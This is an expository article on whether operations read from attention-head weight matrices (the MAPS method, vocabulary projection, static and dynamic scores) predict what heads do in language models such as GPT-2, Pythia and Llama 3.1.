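# Do operations read from attention-head weights predict what the heads do? Correlational and causal tests in large language models

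## What does it mean to read a head's operation from its weights?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Almost all such models are transformers, an architecture characterized by its attention heads. Each head is a small unit that gathers information from earlier positions in the text and writes a transformed version of it to the current one. GPT-2 medium, an OpenAI model from 2019, has 384 heads, and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B has 5,120. Training sets the numbers, called weights, that govern each head, and engineers don't choose what a head will do. Working out what each trained head does is part of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer neural networks.

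Researchers usually study a head by running the model on a set of texts and recording what the head does. They can also study it without running the model, by multiplying the head's weights with the matrices that link the model's internal numbers to words. From the product, they can read which word the head would promote for each input word, such as Paris for France or Cairo for Egypt. A researcher who finds that pattern may label the head "country to capital". The label is a prediction about what the head does when the model runs, and it can be wrong in more than one way.

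### Tokens, the residual stream and the two matrices of a head

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens and Llama 3.1's has about 130,000. The embedding matrix E has one row of d numbers for each token, where d ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. The model first looks up the row for each token in the prompt. At the end, the unembedding matrix U turns a vector of d numbers into one score for each token in the vocabulary. The model gives higher-scoring tokens a higher probability of coming next.

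The layers lie between the two, and each has a block of attention heads and a feed-forward block, a small network that transforms the vector at each position separately. Both blocks add their output to the vector already there. This running vector is called the residual stream, and much of the current way of thinking about it comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), a study from the AI company Anthropic. At any depth, the stream at a position equals the token's original embedding plus everything the heads and feed-forward blocks have added so far.

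A head has four weight matrices, called query, key, value and output. For analysis they combine into two. The QK matrix, W_QK, is the product of the query and key weights, and the VO matrix, W_VO, is the product of the value and output weights (many papers write OV). If X is the residual stream, with one row per token of the prompt, and H is the number of heads in a layer, the head computes

A = softmax(X W_QK Xᵀ / √(d/H))

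Y = A X W_VO

The softmax turns each row of scores into positive attention weights that add up to 1, and a mask prevents each token from attending to later ones. Suppose the prompt is "The capital of France is" and the head, at the last token, places 0.9 of its attention on "France". It then writes to the last position 0.9 times the vector for "France" multiplied by W_VO, plus small contributions from the other tokens. The head uses W_QK to determine how much it attends to each token and W_VO to turn the vectors it reads into its output.

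Elhage and colleagues illustrated the separation by imagining running the model once, storing the attention weights, and running it again with those weights frozen. In a transformer made only of attention layers, the second run is a linear function of the tokens, and the VO matrices do all the remaining computation. They also pointed out that the heads of a layer act independently, without which it would make little sense to ask what a single head writes. Standard code joins the heads' results and multiplies them by one large output matrix, but the sum is the same if each head multiplies its result by its own slice of that matrix and adds the product to the stream separately.

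### Why the product E W_VO U is a table of tokens

On its own W_VO is a d-by-d grid of numbers whose rows and columns mean nothing to a reader. Vocabulary projection gives them meaning by multiplying the grid with the embedding matrix on one side and the unembedding matrix on the other:

M = E W_VO U

Multiplying the row of E for "France" by W_VO gives the vector that the head would write if it attended only to "France" and the stream there still held the bare embedding. Multiplying that vector by U gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. M contains these scores for every input token, so its row for "France" shows what the head promotes when it attends to "France", and the entry in the "Paris" column measures how strongly it promotes "Paris". A head that copies tokens has large entries along the diagonal. A head that suppresses capitals has very low entries where a country-to-capital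 head has high ones.

The older half of the idea concerns vectors. As Katz and Belinkov (2023), in *VISIT*, recount, the pseudonymous author nostalgebraist showed in 2020 that one can multiply a model's intermediate vectors by the final unembedding matrix and read them as ranked lists of tokens, a technique called the logit lens. Elhage and colleagues applied the same thought to weights, and in their simplest case it involves very little guesswork. For a model with a single attention layer and no feed-forward blocks, with X₀ for the embeddings of the prompt, the final scores are

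X₀ U + Σ A X₀ W_VO U

where the sum runs over heads. The rows of X₀ are rows of E, so each head's contribution is a weighted mixture of rows from its table M. Apart from details such as biases and layer normalization (a rescaling of the stream before each block), the table is literally part of the model's calculation. Reading off large entries, the team found heads that copy tokens, and others with more particular habits: when "Israel" stood earlier in the text and the current token was "K", one promoted "nes", on the way to "Knesset". They were frank about the limits. A vocabulary of 50,000 gives a table of 2.5 billion entries per head, and an entry of zero may only mean that another head already does the job.

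Real language models have dozens of layers, so the equality does not hold in them. By layer 20, the stream at "France" holds the embedding plus a remainder r added by earlier layers. Since W_VO is linear, the head's output in token terms splits into a part from the embedding, which M shows, and a part from r, which M omits. The head's output also passes through the later layers before it reaches U.

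Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, a preprint that appeared at the ACL conference in 2023, nevertheless extended the method to all the weights of full pretrained models, and they had a different argument for it. Let U′ be a matrix that undoes U, so that any stream vector x equals (x U) U′. Then what the head writes, expressed in tokens, is

x W_VO U = (x U)(U′ W_VO U)

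The second bracket maps scores over tokens to scores over tokens. The team replaced U′ with E, which in GPT-2 is the transpose of U, because an exact inverse worked badly once they kept only the top few tokens of each list. This gives E W_VO U again. The argument no longer requires the stream to hold a bare embedding, but it does require the stream's contents to make sense as scores over tokens, which is an empirical question.

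Their evidence on it was encouraging but partial. They picked a few of GPT-2 medium's 384 heads by hand and printed the 50 strongest token pairs of each, which showed patterns of gender, geography, spelling and parts of speech. Because the heads were hand-picked, these examples can show that readable heads exist but not how common they are. They also ran the model on 60 film reviews and compared the top tokens of each layer's most active weight vectors with the top tokens of the vector that the layer produced. The overlap was greater than with a randomly drawn vector, so the projected weights were at least somewhat related to the computation.

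Katz and Belinkov checked the choice of matrix on 100 factual prompts that GPT-2 medium completed correctly. Before multiplication by the output weights, the heads' results had almost no token overlap with the output of the attention block or the whole model. After multiplication, an overlap appeared and mostly grew with depth. The value weights alone therefore can't be read in this way, and the product W_VO is the right matrix to project. Katz and Belinkov also found that layer normalization in GPT-2 acts as a filter on which tokens rank highest. Both earlier teams had ignored layer normalization, Dar and colleagues on the ground that it changes a vector's length but not its direction.

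Until recently, most researchers used such tables for a few heads at a time, or for one operation. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (Elhelo and Geva, 2024) developed the table into a general method, MAPS, and applied it to 20 operations in six models. Researchers have also studied the QK matrix this way. According to *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026), Kamoda and colleagues used the first-layer QK matrices of GPT-2 small to explain, without running the model, how it reassembles words from their tokens.

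### Why leave the model switched off?

The main advantage of reading a head's operation from its weights is that nobody has to choose the inputs. A table over the vocabulary has a row for every token, including tokens that no test set contains. A head may do different things on different kinds of text, so a study that uses geography questions will find geography heads and miss whatever else those heads do. Elhelo and Geva argue that catching everything might require running the model over its entire training corpus, which is expensive, and impossible where the developer keeps the data private. They add that the examples that activate a head can mislead whoever interprets them.

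Another reason to read weights is that it requires fewer resources than running the model. Dar and colleagues note that many models are too large for most people to run, while reading weights takes a fraction of the computing power and memory and lets an analyst study a single matrix in isolation.

How much can be read from weights depends on the question. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, gave Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, the middle layers of three small transformers that predict text letter by letter. Kundu asked which heads copy and what language the networks had learned from. In all 15 runs, Claude's answer included the head that Kundu had measured to be copying. Claude also answered "English" every time, which was right for only one of the three networks; the others had learned from Python code and from Japanese in Latin letters. Claude could find the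 head's operation in the weights, but it fell back on the most likely guess for the training text.

### One label, three claims

Someone who uses the label "country to capital" for the head may mean that its weights encode the mapping. In the table M, the row for France would then rank Paris near the top, and the same pattern would hold for a good part of a list of countries. This claim is about matrices, so we can settle it by arithmetic. The static score in MAPS, for example, is the share of such pairs that the table gets right.

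The label may also mean that the head writes the capital when the model runs. For that, the head has to attend to the country, which depends on W_QK, and W_QK is not part of M. The stream at that position must also still hold something that W_VO turns into the capital. A head with a perfect table could still attend mostly to other tokens, such as commas. To check, a researcher runs prompts that mention countries, multiplies the head's output by U and looks for the capital among the top tokens. Repeating this for every head gives each one a score from the run to compare with its score from the weights. The correlation between the two scores measures how closely they rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. A value near 1 means that the weights predict well which heads will write capitals. It does not show whether later parts of the model use what those heads write.

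Most readers will take the label to mean something stronger, that the model relies on this head to name the capital. That can be false even when the head writes "Paris" every time, because other heads may write it as well or a later layer may cancel it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of components that delete information from the stream. A researcher can't distinguish a head that contributes to the answer from one that merely agrees with it by observation alone, and so has to intervene.

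The standard intervention is ablation: removing a component's contribution during a run, by setting it to zero or to a substitute value such as its average, and measuring what changes. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, write the effect as the difference between two runs,

ΔF = F(do(o ← õ)) − F(o)

where F is the output of interest, say the score of "Paris", o is the head's normal output and õ is what replaces it. The "do" marks that the experimenter has forced the value. Their survey rates the evidence from vocabulary projection as correlational and that from interventions as strong, with the warnings that interventions are expensive and can introduce artifacts of their own.

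A drop in accuracy after ablating a head does not prove its label right either. Katz and Belinkov traced the prompt "The capital of Japan is the city of" through GPT-2. In one attention block, the probability of "Tokyo", as read through the logit lens, rose from under 1% to 25%. Of the two heads with the largest outputs there, one projected to "Yamato" and related Japanese concepts and the other to "cities", while their sum projected to "Tokyo". Removing either head might well make the model miss the answer, yet on this reading neither supplied the capital by itself. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, give a more general reason for caution about treating the head as the unit. They split the weights of a small four-layer language model into simple parts according to which ones its behaviour depends on, and the parts in the attention layers typically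 spanned several heads.

A test of the strong reading must measure a score's causal validity, the degree to which the score predicts the effect of intervening on a head. If the score is valid in this sense, removing high-scoring heads should harm tasks that need the operation and do little harm to others. The test needs a control task that the model can do without the operation. It also needs a random-head control, which applies the same ablation to randomly chosen heads, because removing enough of any model will break it. Finally, the test needs a way to reduce a table with billions of entries to a score for each head.

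## How does MAPS turn weights into an operation score?

MAPS (Mapping Attention head Parameters) reduces a head's table M to one number for each operation. Elhelo and Geva presented it at the ACL conference in July 2025. A researcher writes the operation as a list of pairs, such as countries and their capitals, and MAPS computes the static score, which is the share of pairs whose target is among the top few tokens in the source's row of M. The number of heads that receive a label depends on choices made at each step.

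### From an operation to a list of pairs

Elhelo and Geva call an operation a "relation" if a list of source and target tokens can define it. They collected 20 relations in four categories. The algorithmic relations include copying a word and giving its first letter, and the knowledge relations include a country's capital and a product's maker. The linguistic relations, such as antonyms and past tenses, are the largest group with eight. The fourth category has two relations, translation from English to French and from English to Spanish. They took capitals and official languages from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Many of the other word pairs came from earlier researchers' datasets or from ChatGPT, whose suggestions they checked by hand.

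M has rows and columns only for single tokens, so a pair is usable only if both of its words are single tokens. This depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Elhelo and Geva put a space before each word, because more words are single tokens in that form, and discarded pairs in which either word was still split. If 30 or fewer pairs remained, they dropped the relation for that tokenizer. Of the 20 relations, 19 remained for the two Llama 3.1 models, 18 for GPT-2 xl and Microsoft's Phi-2, and 15 for the two Pythia models from the research group EleutherAI.

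Some of the lists are short. Country to capital has 45 pairs for Llama 3.1, 43 for GPT-2 xl and only 32 for Pythia, while noun to pronoun has more than 230 for every tokenizer. The filter also favours common words, since these tend to be single tokens. A score for country to capital therefore covers only a few dozen well-known countries. MAPS also can't score an operation that can't be expressed as a list of token pairs, such as completing an idiom.

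### From the table to a score

For each head, MAPS computes M = E W_VO U. In five of the six models, Elhelo and Geva first passed every row of E through the first layer's feed-forward block, including the layer normalization before it, and used the output in place of E. Gould, Ong and colleagues had taken a similar step in *Successor Heads* (2023) when they searched language models for heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday". Heads in later layers never receive a bare embedding, so the block's output is a more realistic input for them, but using it makes M depend on the weights of another component as well.

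The heads of the first layer run before the feed-forward block, so the table uses E unchanged for them. Elhelo and Geva also left out the feed-forward step for Llama 3.1 70B, where they observed better results without it. They do not explain why this model differs, so anyone applying MAPS to a new model has no rule for choosing between the two versions.

Now let D_R be the list of pairs for a relation R, and let m_s be the row of M for the source token s. The static score is

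φ_R(M) = (1 / |D_R|) Σ 1[t ∈ topk(m_s)]

The sum runs over all pairs (s, t) in the list. The term 1[…] equals 1 if the target t is among the k highest entries of the row, and 0 otherwise. The ranking covers the whole vocabulary, so in GPT-2 xl "Paris" is ranked against about 50,000 tokens, not only other capitals.

A toy model with four tokens and vectors of length 2 shows the calculation. Let the embedding of France be (1, 0) and that of Egypt (0, 1), and let the head have the matrix

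W_VO = [[2, 0], [1.5, 1]]

The columns of U are (1, 0) for Paris, (0, 1) for Cairo, (−1, 0) for France and (0, −1) for Egypt. Multiplying the embedding of France by W_VO gives (2, 0), and multiplying that of Egypt gives (1.5, 1). The products of these two vectors with U are the rows of M:

| Source | Paris | Cairo | France | Egypt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Egypt | 1.5 | 1 | −1.5 | −1 |

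With k = 1, the head scores 1/2 because its top token is Paris for both France and Egypt, which is correct only for France. With k = 2, the score rises to 1 because Cairo enters the list for Egypt. The weights are the same in both cases, so a static score means little without the value of k.

Elhelo and Geva set k to 10 for most relations in GPT-2 xl, Phi-2 and Pythia, and to 25 in the Llama 3.1 models. For copying and name copying they used the stricter values k = 1 and k = 3 respectively. They used larger values for Llama 3.1 because its vocabulary is more than twice as big and has more tokens for the same idea. Their example is "love", for which they list three variants in GPT-2's vocabulary and eleven in Llama 3.1's, including French, German and Italian words. The two main settings cover nearly the same share of the vocabulary, about 0.02% (10 of 50,000 tokens and 25 of 130,000).

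MAPS uses a variant of the score for heads that push an answer down. It takes the top k tokens of the negated row, −m_s, which are the tokens that the head suppresses most. In the toy example, France ranks first in the negated row for France, and Egypt ranks second, after France, in the negated row for Egypt. The same head therefore scores 1 at k = 2 for suppressing copies of the source word, as well as 1 for capitals.

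The last choice is the threshold. Elhelo and Geva say that a head implements a relation, and call it a relation head, if its static score is at least 15%. For the country-to-capital relation, this means 5 of the 32 pairs in Pythia and 7 of the 45 in Llama 3.1. A head can therefore count as a country-to-capital head even if its table gives the wrong answer for more than four in five countries. Many heads score far higher, and the best ones for this relation reach 98% in GPT-2 xl and 97% in Pythia 12B. The scores are spread out between these extremes, so the threshold doesn't separate two distinct groups of heads.

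### Head counts in six models

The table gives the number of relation heads for six of the 20 relations. A dash means that too few pairs survived the tokenizer.

| Model | Country to capital | Name copying | Adjective to comparative | Word to first letter | Year to following year | Word to homophone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 xl | 60 | 71 | 45 | 4 | 47 | 0 |
| Phi-2 | 17 | 25 | 47 | 5 | 16 | 0 |
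| Pythia 6.9B | 26 | 27 | 27 | 13 | 14 | 0 |
| Pythia 12B | 31 | 23 | 28 | 13 | 22 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 3 | 8 | 15 | – | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26 | 14 | 25 | 19 | – | 2 |

The counts do not always grow with model size. GPT-2 xl, the smallest of the six models, has 60 country-to-capital heads among 1,200 (5%), while Llama 3.1 70B has 26 among 5,120 (0.5%). The Llama counts may also overstate the number of separate mechanisms, because small groups of heads in these models share key and value weights, and Elhelo and Geva found that heads in the same group often pass for the same relation. The homophone column is somewhat reassuring because it shows that MAPS does not find heads for every list.

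Most relation heads are in the middle and upper layers. The early layers may work with information that tokens can't express well, in which case their low scores are little guide to what they do. Many heads pass the threshold for several relations. In GPT-2 xl, 38% of the relation heads have relations from more than one category, compared with 11% in Llama 3.1 70B. Between 20% and 36% of relation heads, depending on the model, pass for at least one suppression variant. A label such as "country to capital" is therefore often an incomplete description even of the head's table.

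### Would a head without the operation pass?

Elhelo and Geva worried that heads might reach the low threshold of 15% without having learned anything, because related tokens have similar embeddings and this similarity alone could produce some correct pairs. To check, they scored random matrices in the same way as the heads. For every layer, they drew as many random matrices as the layer has heads, each with the shape of W_VO, from a normal distribution with the mean and standard deviation of the layer's real matrices.

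In five of the six models, no random matrix passed for any relation. In GPT-2 xl, 5 random matrices passed, compared with 250 heads in the trained model. If trained heads passed by chance at the same rate, about 2% of the model's labelled heads would be false positives.

This result rules out only pure noise. If a matrix ranked 50,000 tokens at random, each capital would have a 1 in 5,000 chance of reaching the top ten, and the chance of five or more hits among 32 countries would be less than one in a trillion. Real embeddings have more structure than that, as the five matrices in GPT-2 xl suggest. Still, almost any matrix without learned structure would fail the test, so we learn little when these matrices fail.

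The random matrices also have higher rank than the matrices of real heads, where rank is the number of independent directions a matrix can pass on. A d-by-d matrix of independent random numbers almost certainly has full rank. A trained head's matrix has lower rank because the head first maps the stream to a much shorter vector. Dar and colleagues write W_VO as a sum of d/H matrices of rank one, where H is the number of heads in the layer, so its rank is at most d/H, the head dimension. In GPT-2 xl, d is 1,600 and the head dimension is 64, so a real head reads at most 64 independent directions of the stream and writes into at most 64, while the random matrices use all 1,600.

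One might fix this by multiplying a random value matrix by a random output matrix, which gives the right rank. With normally distributed entries, however, the product still sends any single source token in a completely random direction. The chance of a hit on one pair stays the same, and only the tendency of hits to occur together changes. A harder test would keep most of what training has given the head and destroy only the mapping. The singular value decomposition makes this possible by splitting the head's matrix into W_VO = A S Bᵀ, where A contains the directions that the head reads, B those that it writes, and S the strengths of the connections between them. Inserting a random rotation Q gives a scrambled head,

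W_null = A S Q Bᵀ

A scrambled copy of a head reads from and writes into the same spaces as the original, with the same strengths and rank, but connects inputs to outputs at random. If a head writes mostly in directions that stand for cities, its scrambled copies would promote cities too, and some capitals would reach the top ten by chance. The head's score would therefore have to be well above those of its copies to show that it connects countries to their capitals.

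*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* describes a similar problem in measuring how much the spaces used by different heads overlap. It compares the overlaps with those of random spaces that do have the head dimension. The random distribution still had the wrong spread for the type of weight pairing that came closest to it, and the paper recommends a baseline built from the observed weights.

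Another weakness is in the score itself and would remain with any random matrix. The formula gives credit for each target in the top k but doesn't penalize a head for promoting the same target for every source. If the toy head's matrix were [[1.5, 1], [1.5, 1]], the head would write (1.5, 1) for both France and Egypt, so it couldn't distinguish them. Its score would still be 1/2 at k = 1 and 1 at k = 2.

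With real lists, a head that always promotes the same k capitals can score up to k divided by the number of pairs. This limit is 23% in GPT-2 xl, 31% in Pythia and 56% in Llama 3.1, all above the threshold. The best country-to-capital heads in GPT-2 xl, Pythia and Llama 3.1 70B score well above their limits, so they must respond to the country. The best head in Llama 3.1 8B scores 49%, below its limit, so its score alone can't show whether it responds to the country. The problem is worse for noun to pronoun, where a head that promotes "he", "she", "it" and "they" after every noun could come close to a perfect score.

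For some relations, the published scores can partly show whether what a head promotes depends on the input word. The lists for first and last letters contain nearly the same words, so a head that promoted most of the alphabet after every word would score well on both. In Llama 3.1 70B, the best first-letter head scores 0.95, but no head scores above 0.16 for last letters, so what the strongest first-letter heads promote evidently depends on the word.

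Gould and colleagues used a rule that is less prone to this problem. They counted a success only if the head scored the correct successor above every other token in the same sequence, so "Tuesday" had to score higher than all the other days. A head that always promotes the same day therefore gets at most one day right. A head had to succeed on more than half of the tokens in their dataset. However, the rule still counts a success if "Tuesday" scores higher than the other days but ranks below thousands of unrelated tokens.

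Shuffling the country-capital pairs would add the missing check to MAPS with little extra computation. This test keeps the head's table fixed, randomly reassigns the capitals among the countries and recomputes the score. A head that promotes the same capitals for every country scores about the same on the shuffled list, while a head that maps each country to its own capital scores much lower. Together with the scrambled heads, this would test whether the weights encode the operation named in the label. It would not show that the head writes capitals during a run or that the model needs the head. Elhelo and Geva ran separate correlation and ablation experiments for those questions.

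### Asking GPT-4o to name the operation

A score needs a relation to start from, so MAPS can overlook any operation that nobody thought to list. Elhelo and Geva therefore added a second mode that starts from the head. It first looks for salient tokens, those to which the head responds most strongly. If e_t is the embedding of token t, its salience is

σ_t = ‖e_t W_VO‖ / ‖e_t‖

This is the factor by which the head lengthens or shortens the token's vector. In the toy example it is 2 for France and about 1.8 for Egypt. Dar and colleagues had instead taken the largest entries of the whole table, which favours tokens with long embedding vectors and can produce a list drawn from a single row. In GPT-2 xl, the two methods select almost entirely different token pairs.

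For each head, the pipeline takes the 30 most salient tokens and the top five tokens in each of their rows. It then prompts GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to describe the pattern in this list or answer "Unclear". Elhelo and Geva ran it on all 2,224 heads of GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B, and GPT-4o described a pattern for 62% of them. The share was between 60% and 96% in the middle and upper layers and lower in the early and last ones. One head in Pythia maps units of time to longer ones, such as "week" to "month" and "month" to "year". Another maps historical figures to dates, ranking 1943 first for Roosevelt. Researchers would be unlikely to include either relation in a list written in advance.

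To check the descriptions, five graduate students examined a random sample of 272 heads. They read the same token lists along with GPT-4o's answer, and judged whether there was a pattern and how well the answer described it. GPT-4o was right about whether there was a pattern in 80% of cases. It identified 95% of the patterns the students saw, and they rated fewer than 2% of its descriptions as poor.

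In 87% of the errors, GPT-4o described a pattern where the students saw none. These rates imply that roughly one in four of its descriptions had no visible pattern behind it. The true figure could be higher, because the students had seen GPT-4o's answer, and a pattern is easier to see once someone has suggested it. They also defined a pattern generously. For instance, a head had one if it mapped all its salient tokens to numbers, whatever the tokens were.

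The 80% figure therefore measures whether a description is plausible, given a list of 30 tokens and their top matches. The students did not see the model run, and no one removed a head to test its description, so a description can fit the list and still be wrong about the head's role.

Work on a related method shows that descriptions of a model's internals can seem plausible without reflecting computation the model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders, small auxiliary networks that split a model's internal vectors into features, each active on only a few tokens. They had a language model describe the features, then tested how well the descriptions predicted where each feature was active, both in trained Pythia models and in copies whose weights they had replaced with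 random numbers of the same mean and variance. In many settings the descriptions scored about as well for the random copies as for the trained models, and the gap was smallest in the larger models.

The descriptions of the random models may have been true. Many of those models' features responded to only one or a few tokens, a pattern that is easy to describe and requires no training. Heap and colleagues studied features of running models, not weight tables, so their result does not directly apply to GPT-4o's labels. But Elhelo and Geva scored their random matrices only on the predefined relations. Giving GPT-4o the token lists of random or scrambled heads would show how many of the 62% it would have labelled anyway.

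## Do the scores agree with what heads write when the model runs?

Elhelo and Geva compared the weights with the running model by giving every head a second score for each relation, based on what the head writes while the model reads a prompt. They put each source word s into four templates: "This is a document about s", "No s means no", "The story of s contains" and "When I think about s I think about". They used templates rather than the word alone because many heads attend heavily to the first token of a text, whatever it is, which could distort the result.

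At the source word, they took each head's output y_s, multiplied it by U and checked whether the target was among the top k tokens. The dynamic score is the share of pairs that pass:

φ*_R(h) = (1 / |D_R|) Σ 1[t ∈ topk(y_s U)]

The dynamic score uses the same pairs and the same k as the static score. If a head in GPT-2 xl promotes the right capital for 20 of the 43 countries, its dynamic score is 20/43, or 47%.

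They calculated this score under two conditions. In the free condition, the head attends as it normally would. In the restricted condition, it attends only to the source word. Only the measured head is restricted, so the earlier layers run as usual and the stream at the source word contains everything they have added. Even in the free condition, the head can draw only on the source word and the words before it, which range from one ("No") to five ("This is a document about").

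For each relation, Elhelo and Geva then calculated the correlation between the static and dynamic scores across the heads of a model. They do not name the coefficient. For the terms "strong" and "very strong" they cite a 2018 guide by Schober, Boer and Schwarte, which discusses both Pearson's and Spearman's coefficients. Pearson's measures how close the points come to a straight line, and Spearman's does the same after replacing the scores with their ranks. They more likely used Pearson's, since it is the usual default, but the published numbers are not enough to confirm this.

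### Correlations in five models

Elhelo and Geva report correlations for five of their six models, all except Phi-2. The table gives the correlations for nine relations in three of the models, with the restricted condition first and the free condition second.

| Relation | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 0.93 / 0.88 | 0.85 / 0.85 | 0.93 / 0.89 |
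| Name copying | 0.94 / 0.89 | 0.95 / 0.95 | 0.86 / 0.57 |
| Copying | 0.84 / 0.81 | 0.76 / 0.73 | 0.89 / 0.60 |
| Adjective to comparative | 0.90 / 0.88 | 0.85 / 0.86 | 0.92 / 0.80 |
| Verb to past tense | 0.90 / 0.80 | 0.91 / 0.86 | 0.89 / 0.71 |
| Noun to pronoun | 0.57 / 0.41 | 0.89 / 0.79 | 0.85 / 0.74 |
| Word to first letter | 0.88 / 0.78 | 0.90 / 0.78 | 0.84 / 0.62 |
| Word to last letter | 0.66 / 0.39 | 0.67 / 0.36 | 0.36 / 0.17 |
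| Work to location | 0.58 / 0.58 | 0.44 / 0.45 | 0.75 / 0.64 |

Most correlations are high when the head attends only to the source word (the restricted condition), but fewer are high when it can also attend to other words (the free condition). In Llama 3.1 8B, 16 of the 19 relations reach 0.7 in the restricted condition and 12 do in the free condition. In Pythia 12B, the count falls from 13 of 15 to 8. The correlation for country to capital stays high in every model, but the correlation for copying falls from 0.88 to 0.45 in Pythia 6.9B.

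Elhelo and Geva suggest that a head may switch its operation depending on the context. But the head's W_VO is the same in both conditions, so only the mixture of tokens it reads can have changed. A copying head that attends to "document" in the first template will write "document", which counts as a miss if the source word is "walk". The strict setting for copying probably makes this worse. In Pythia, the source word has to be the head's top token, so one other copied word can displace it, whereas a capital only has to stay in the top ten.

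Some relations have low correlations even in the restricted condition. Elhelo and Geva point out that several of these are relations that no head in the model performs well. This may explain the low correlation for work to location in Llama 3.1 8B, where the best head gets only 10% of the pairs right (about 5 of 48), so there is hardly any variation for the dynamic score to match. But a relation that heads perform poorly can still have a high correlation. In the same model, the best head for homophones scores only 8%, and the correlation is 0.85. The correlation can also be low when a head performs better, as in Llama 3.1 70B, where the best noun-to-pronoun head scores 33% and the correlation is only 0.57.

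### Heads that push answers down

The suppression scores, which count the tokens that a head lowers most, show a wider spread. The clearest successes are the heads that suppress copies of names. In the restricted condition, their correlations are 0.98 or 0.99 in Llama 3.1 8B, both Pythia models and GPT-2 xl. With free attention, the correlations fall to 0.89 in Llama 3.1 8B, 0.70 in Pythia 6.9B, 0.61 in GPT-2 xl and 0.58 in Pythia 12B.

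For suppression of capitals, the correlation differs widely between two similar models. Pythia 6.9B has a correlation of 0.89 in the restricted condition and 0.93 in the free one, while Pythia 12B has 0.61 and 0.32. The best head for this operation in Pythia 12B scores 56%, so a lack of capable heads can't explain the poor agreement. For suppression of pronouns, the correlation falls from 0.90 in the restricted condition to 0.28 in the free one in Pythia 6.9B, and from 0.81 to 0.35 in Llama 3.1 8B. A high suppression score in the weights is therefore weaker evidence of what a head does when the model runs than a high score for promoting an answer.

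### What the restricted condition tests

The formulas show that the restricted comparison is narrower than it may seem. Let ê_s be the vector that MAPS uses for the source word, which is its embedding, in most cases after the first feed-forward block. Let x_s be the vector that the head actually receives at that word, after all the earlier layers and the layer normalization. Apart from the biases, the two scores rank tokens by

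static: ê_s W_VO U

restricted dynamic: x_s W_VO U

Both lines use the same W_VO, U, pairs and k, and differ only in the input vector. A high correlation in this condition therefore means that, for these heads, the embedding is a good stand-in for the state in the middle of the model. This is an inference from the formulas alone.

The toy head from the previous section shows how a head's input can change its score. Its table ranked Paris first for Egypt because the embedding (0, 1) gave the output (1.5, 1), with 1.5 for Paris and 1 for Cairo. Suppose earlier layers add (−0.5, 0) to the stream at "Egypt". The head then receives (−0.5, 1) and writes (0.5, 1), which puts Cairo first. If nothing changes for France, the head has a static score of 1/2 and a dynamic score of 1 at k = 1, even though its weights are the same.

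In a real model, x_s equals a multiple of ê_s plus a remainder r, and the scores agree when r W_VO U does not change the top of the ranking much. This can happen because r is small or because r W_VO is small even when r is not. For heads in the first layer, agreement is almost automatic, since the embedding has barely changed yet. Normalization can still affect the ranking in any layer, because although dividing a vector by its length leaves the ranking unchanged, rescaling each coordinate by a learned amount may not. Biases can also cause disagreement, because Elhelo and Geva included the value bias in the dynamic score but not in the static one.

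The result is still informative, because the remainder r could easily have made the method fail in deep models. Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers, and most of its relation heads are in the middle and upper ones, yet the restricted correlation for country to capital is 0.93. For that relation, a table built from embeddings is a good guide to what the heads do with the vectors they receive when the model runs.

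But the correlation does not show that the model uses these heads. It also can't reveal when a head promotes the same few capitals for every country, because that head's score is about the same whether computed from its table or from a run.

### What free attention adds

When attention is free, the head's output at the source word is a mixture,

y_s = Σ a_j x_j W_VO

where a_j is the attention that the source word gives to token j. The score now also depends on the QK matrix. If the head places most of its attention on earlier words, their contributions may push the target out of the top k. Katz and Belinkov saw the same dependence in GPT-2 medium, where the tokens to which a head attended most contributed vectors whose top words were closest to those of the head's whole output.

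The prompts test this only at the source word's own position. To complete "The capital of France is", a head would have to attend from "is", where the model makes its prediction, back to "France" and write the capital at "is". In "This is a document about France", the head writes at "France" itself, where "Paris" is not a likely next word. A head could therefore do well on these prompts without ever writing a capital where the model has to predict one. A head that attends to countries only when completing the text requires a fact about them would do badly.

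The dynamic score also ignores how much the head writes. Suppose a head places 1% of its attention on "France" and 99% on a token that its W_VO turns into almost nothing. Its output would be a very short vector pointing towards "Paris". "Paris" would rank first and count as a full hit, though the head had added almost nothing to the stream. This matters in practice, because when Katz and Belinkov ranked the heads of each attention block by output length, only the few heads with the longest outputs shared top tokens with the whole block's output.

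Other scores keep the size. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026), which looks for heads that retrieve information from a text, gives each source position j the score

φ_j = α_j · uᵀ w_j

Here α_j is the attention on that position, w_j is the vector that the head would write from it at full attention, and u is the direction of the answer. The head in the example would score close to zero because α_j is only 0.01. Earlier methods for finding retrieval heads used only the attention and ignored what the head writes. The paper shows that its score reduces to theirs if the head would write the same thing from every position. The dynamic score in MAPS measures what the head writes but ignores the amount of attention, so a head with a high dynamic score might still contribute too little to matter.

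### Most heads score zero

Elhelo and Geva report that nearly all their correlations are statistically significant, with p-values as small as a computer can represent. A p-value here is the probability of a correlation at least this strong if the two scores were unrelated, and it depends heavily on the number of data points. For Llama 3.1 8B, the p-values fit a sample of 4,096 points, with each of the model's 1,024 heads counted once for each of the four templates. With that many points, any correlation above about 0.03 passes the usual 5% test. Last letters in Pythia 12B have a p-value below 10⁻³⁹ in the free condition, but the correlation is only 0.17. If the coefficient is Pearson's, the static score accounts for about 3% of the variation. The points are also not independent, because each head appears four times with the same static score.

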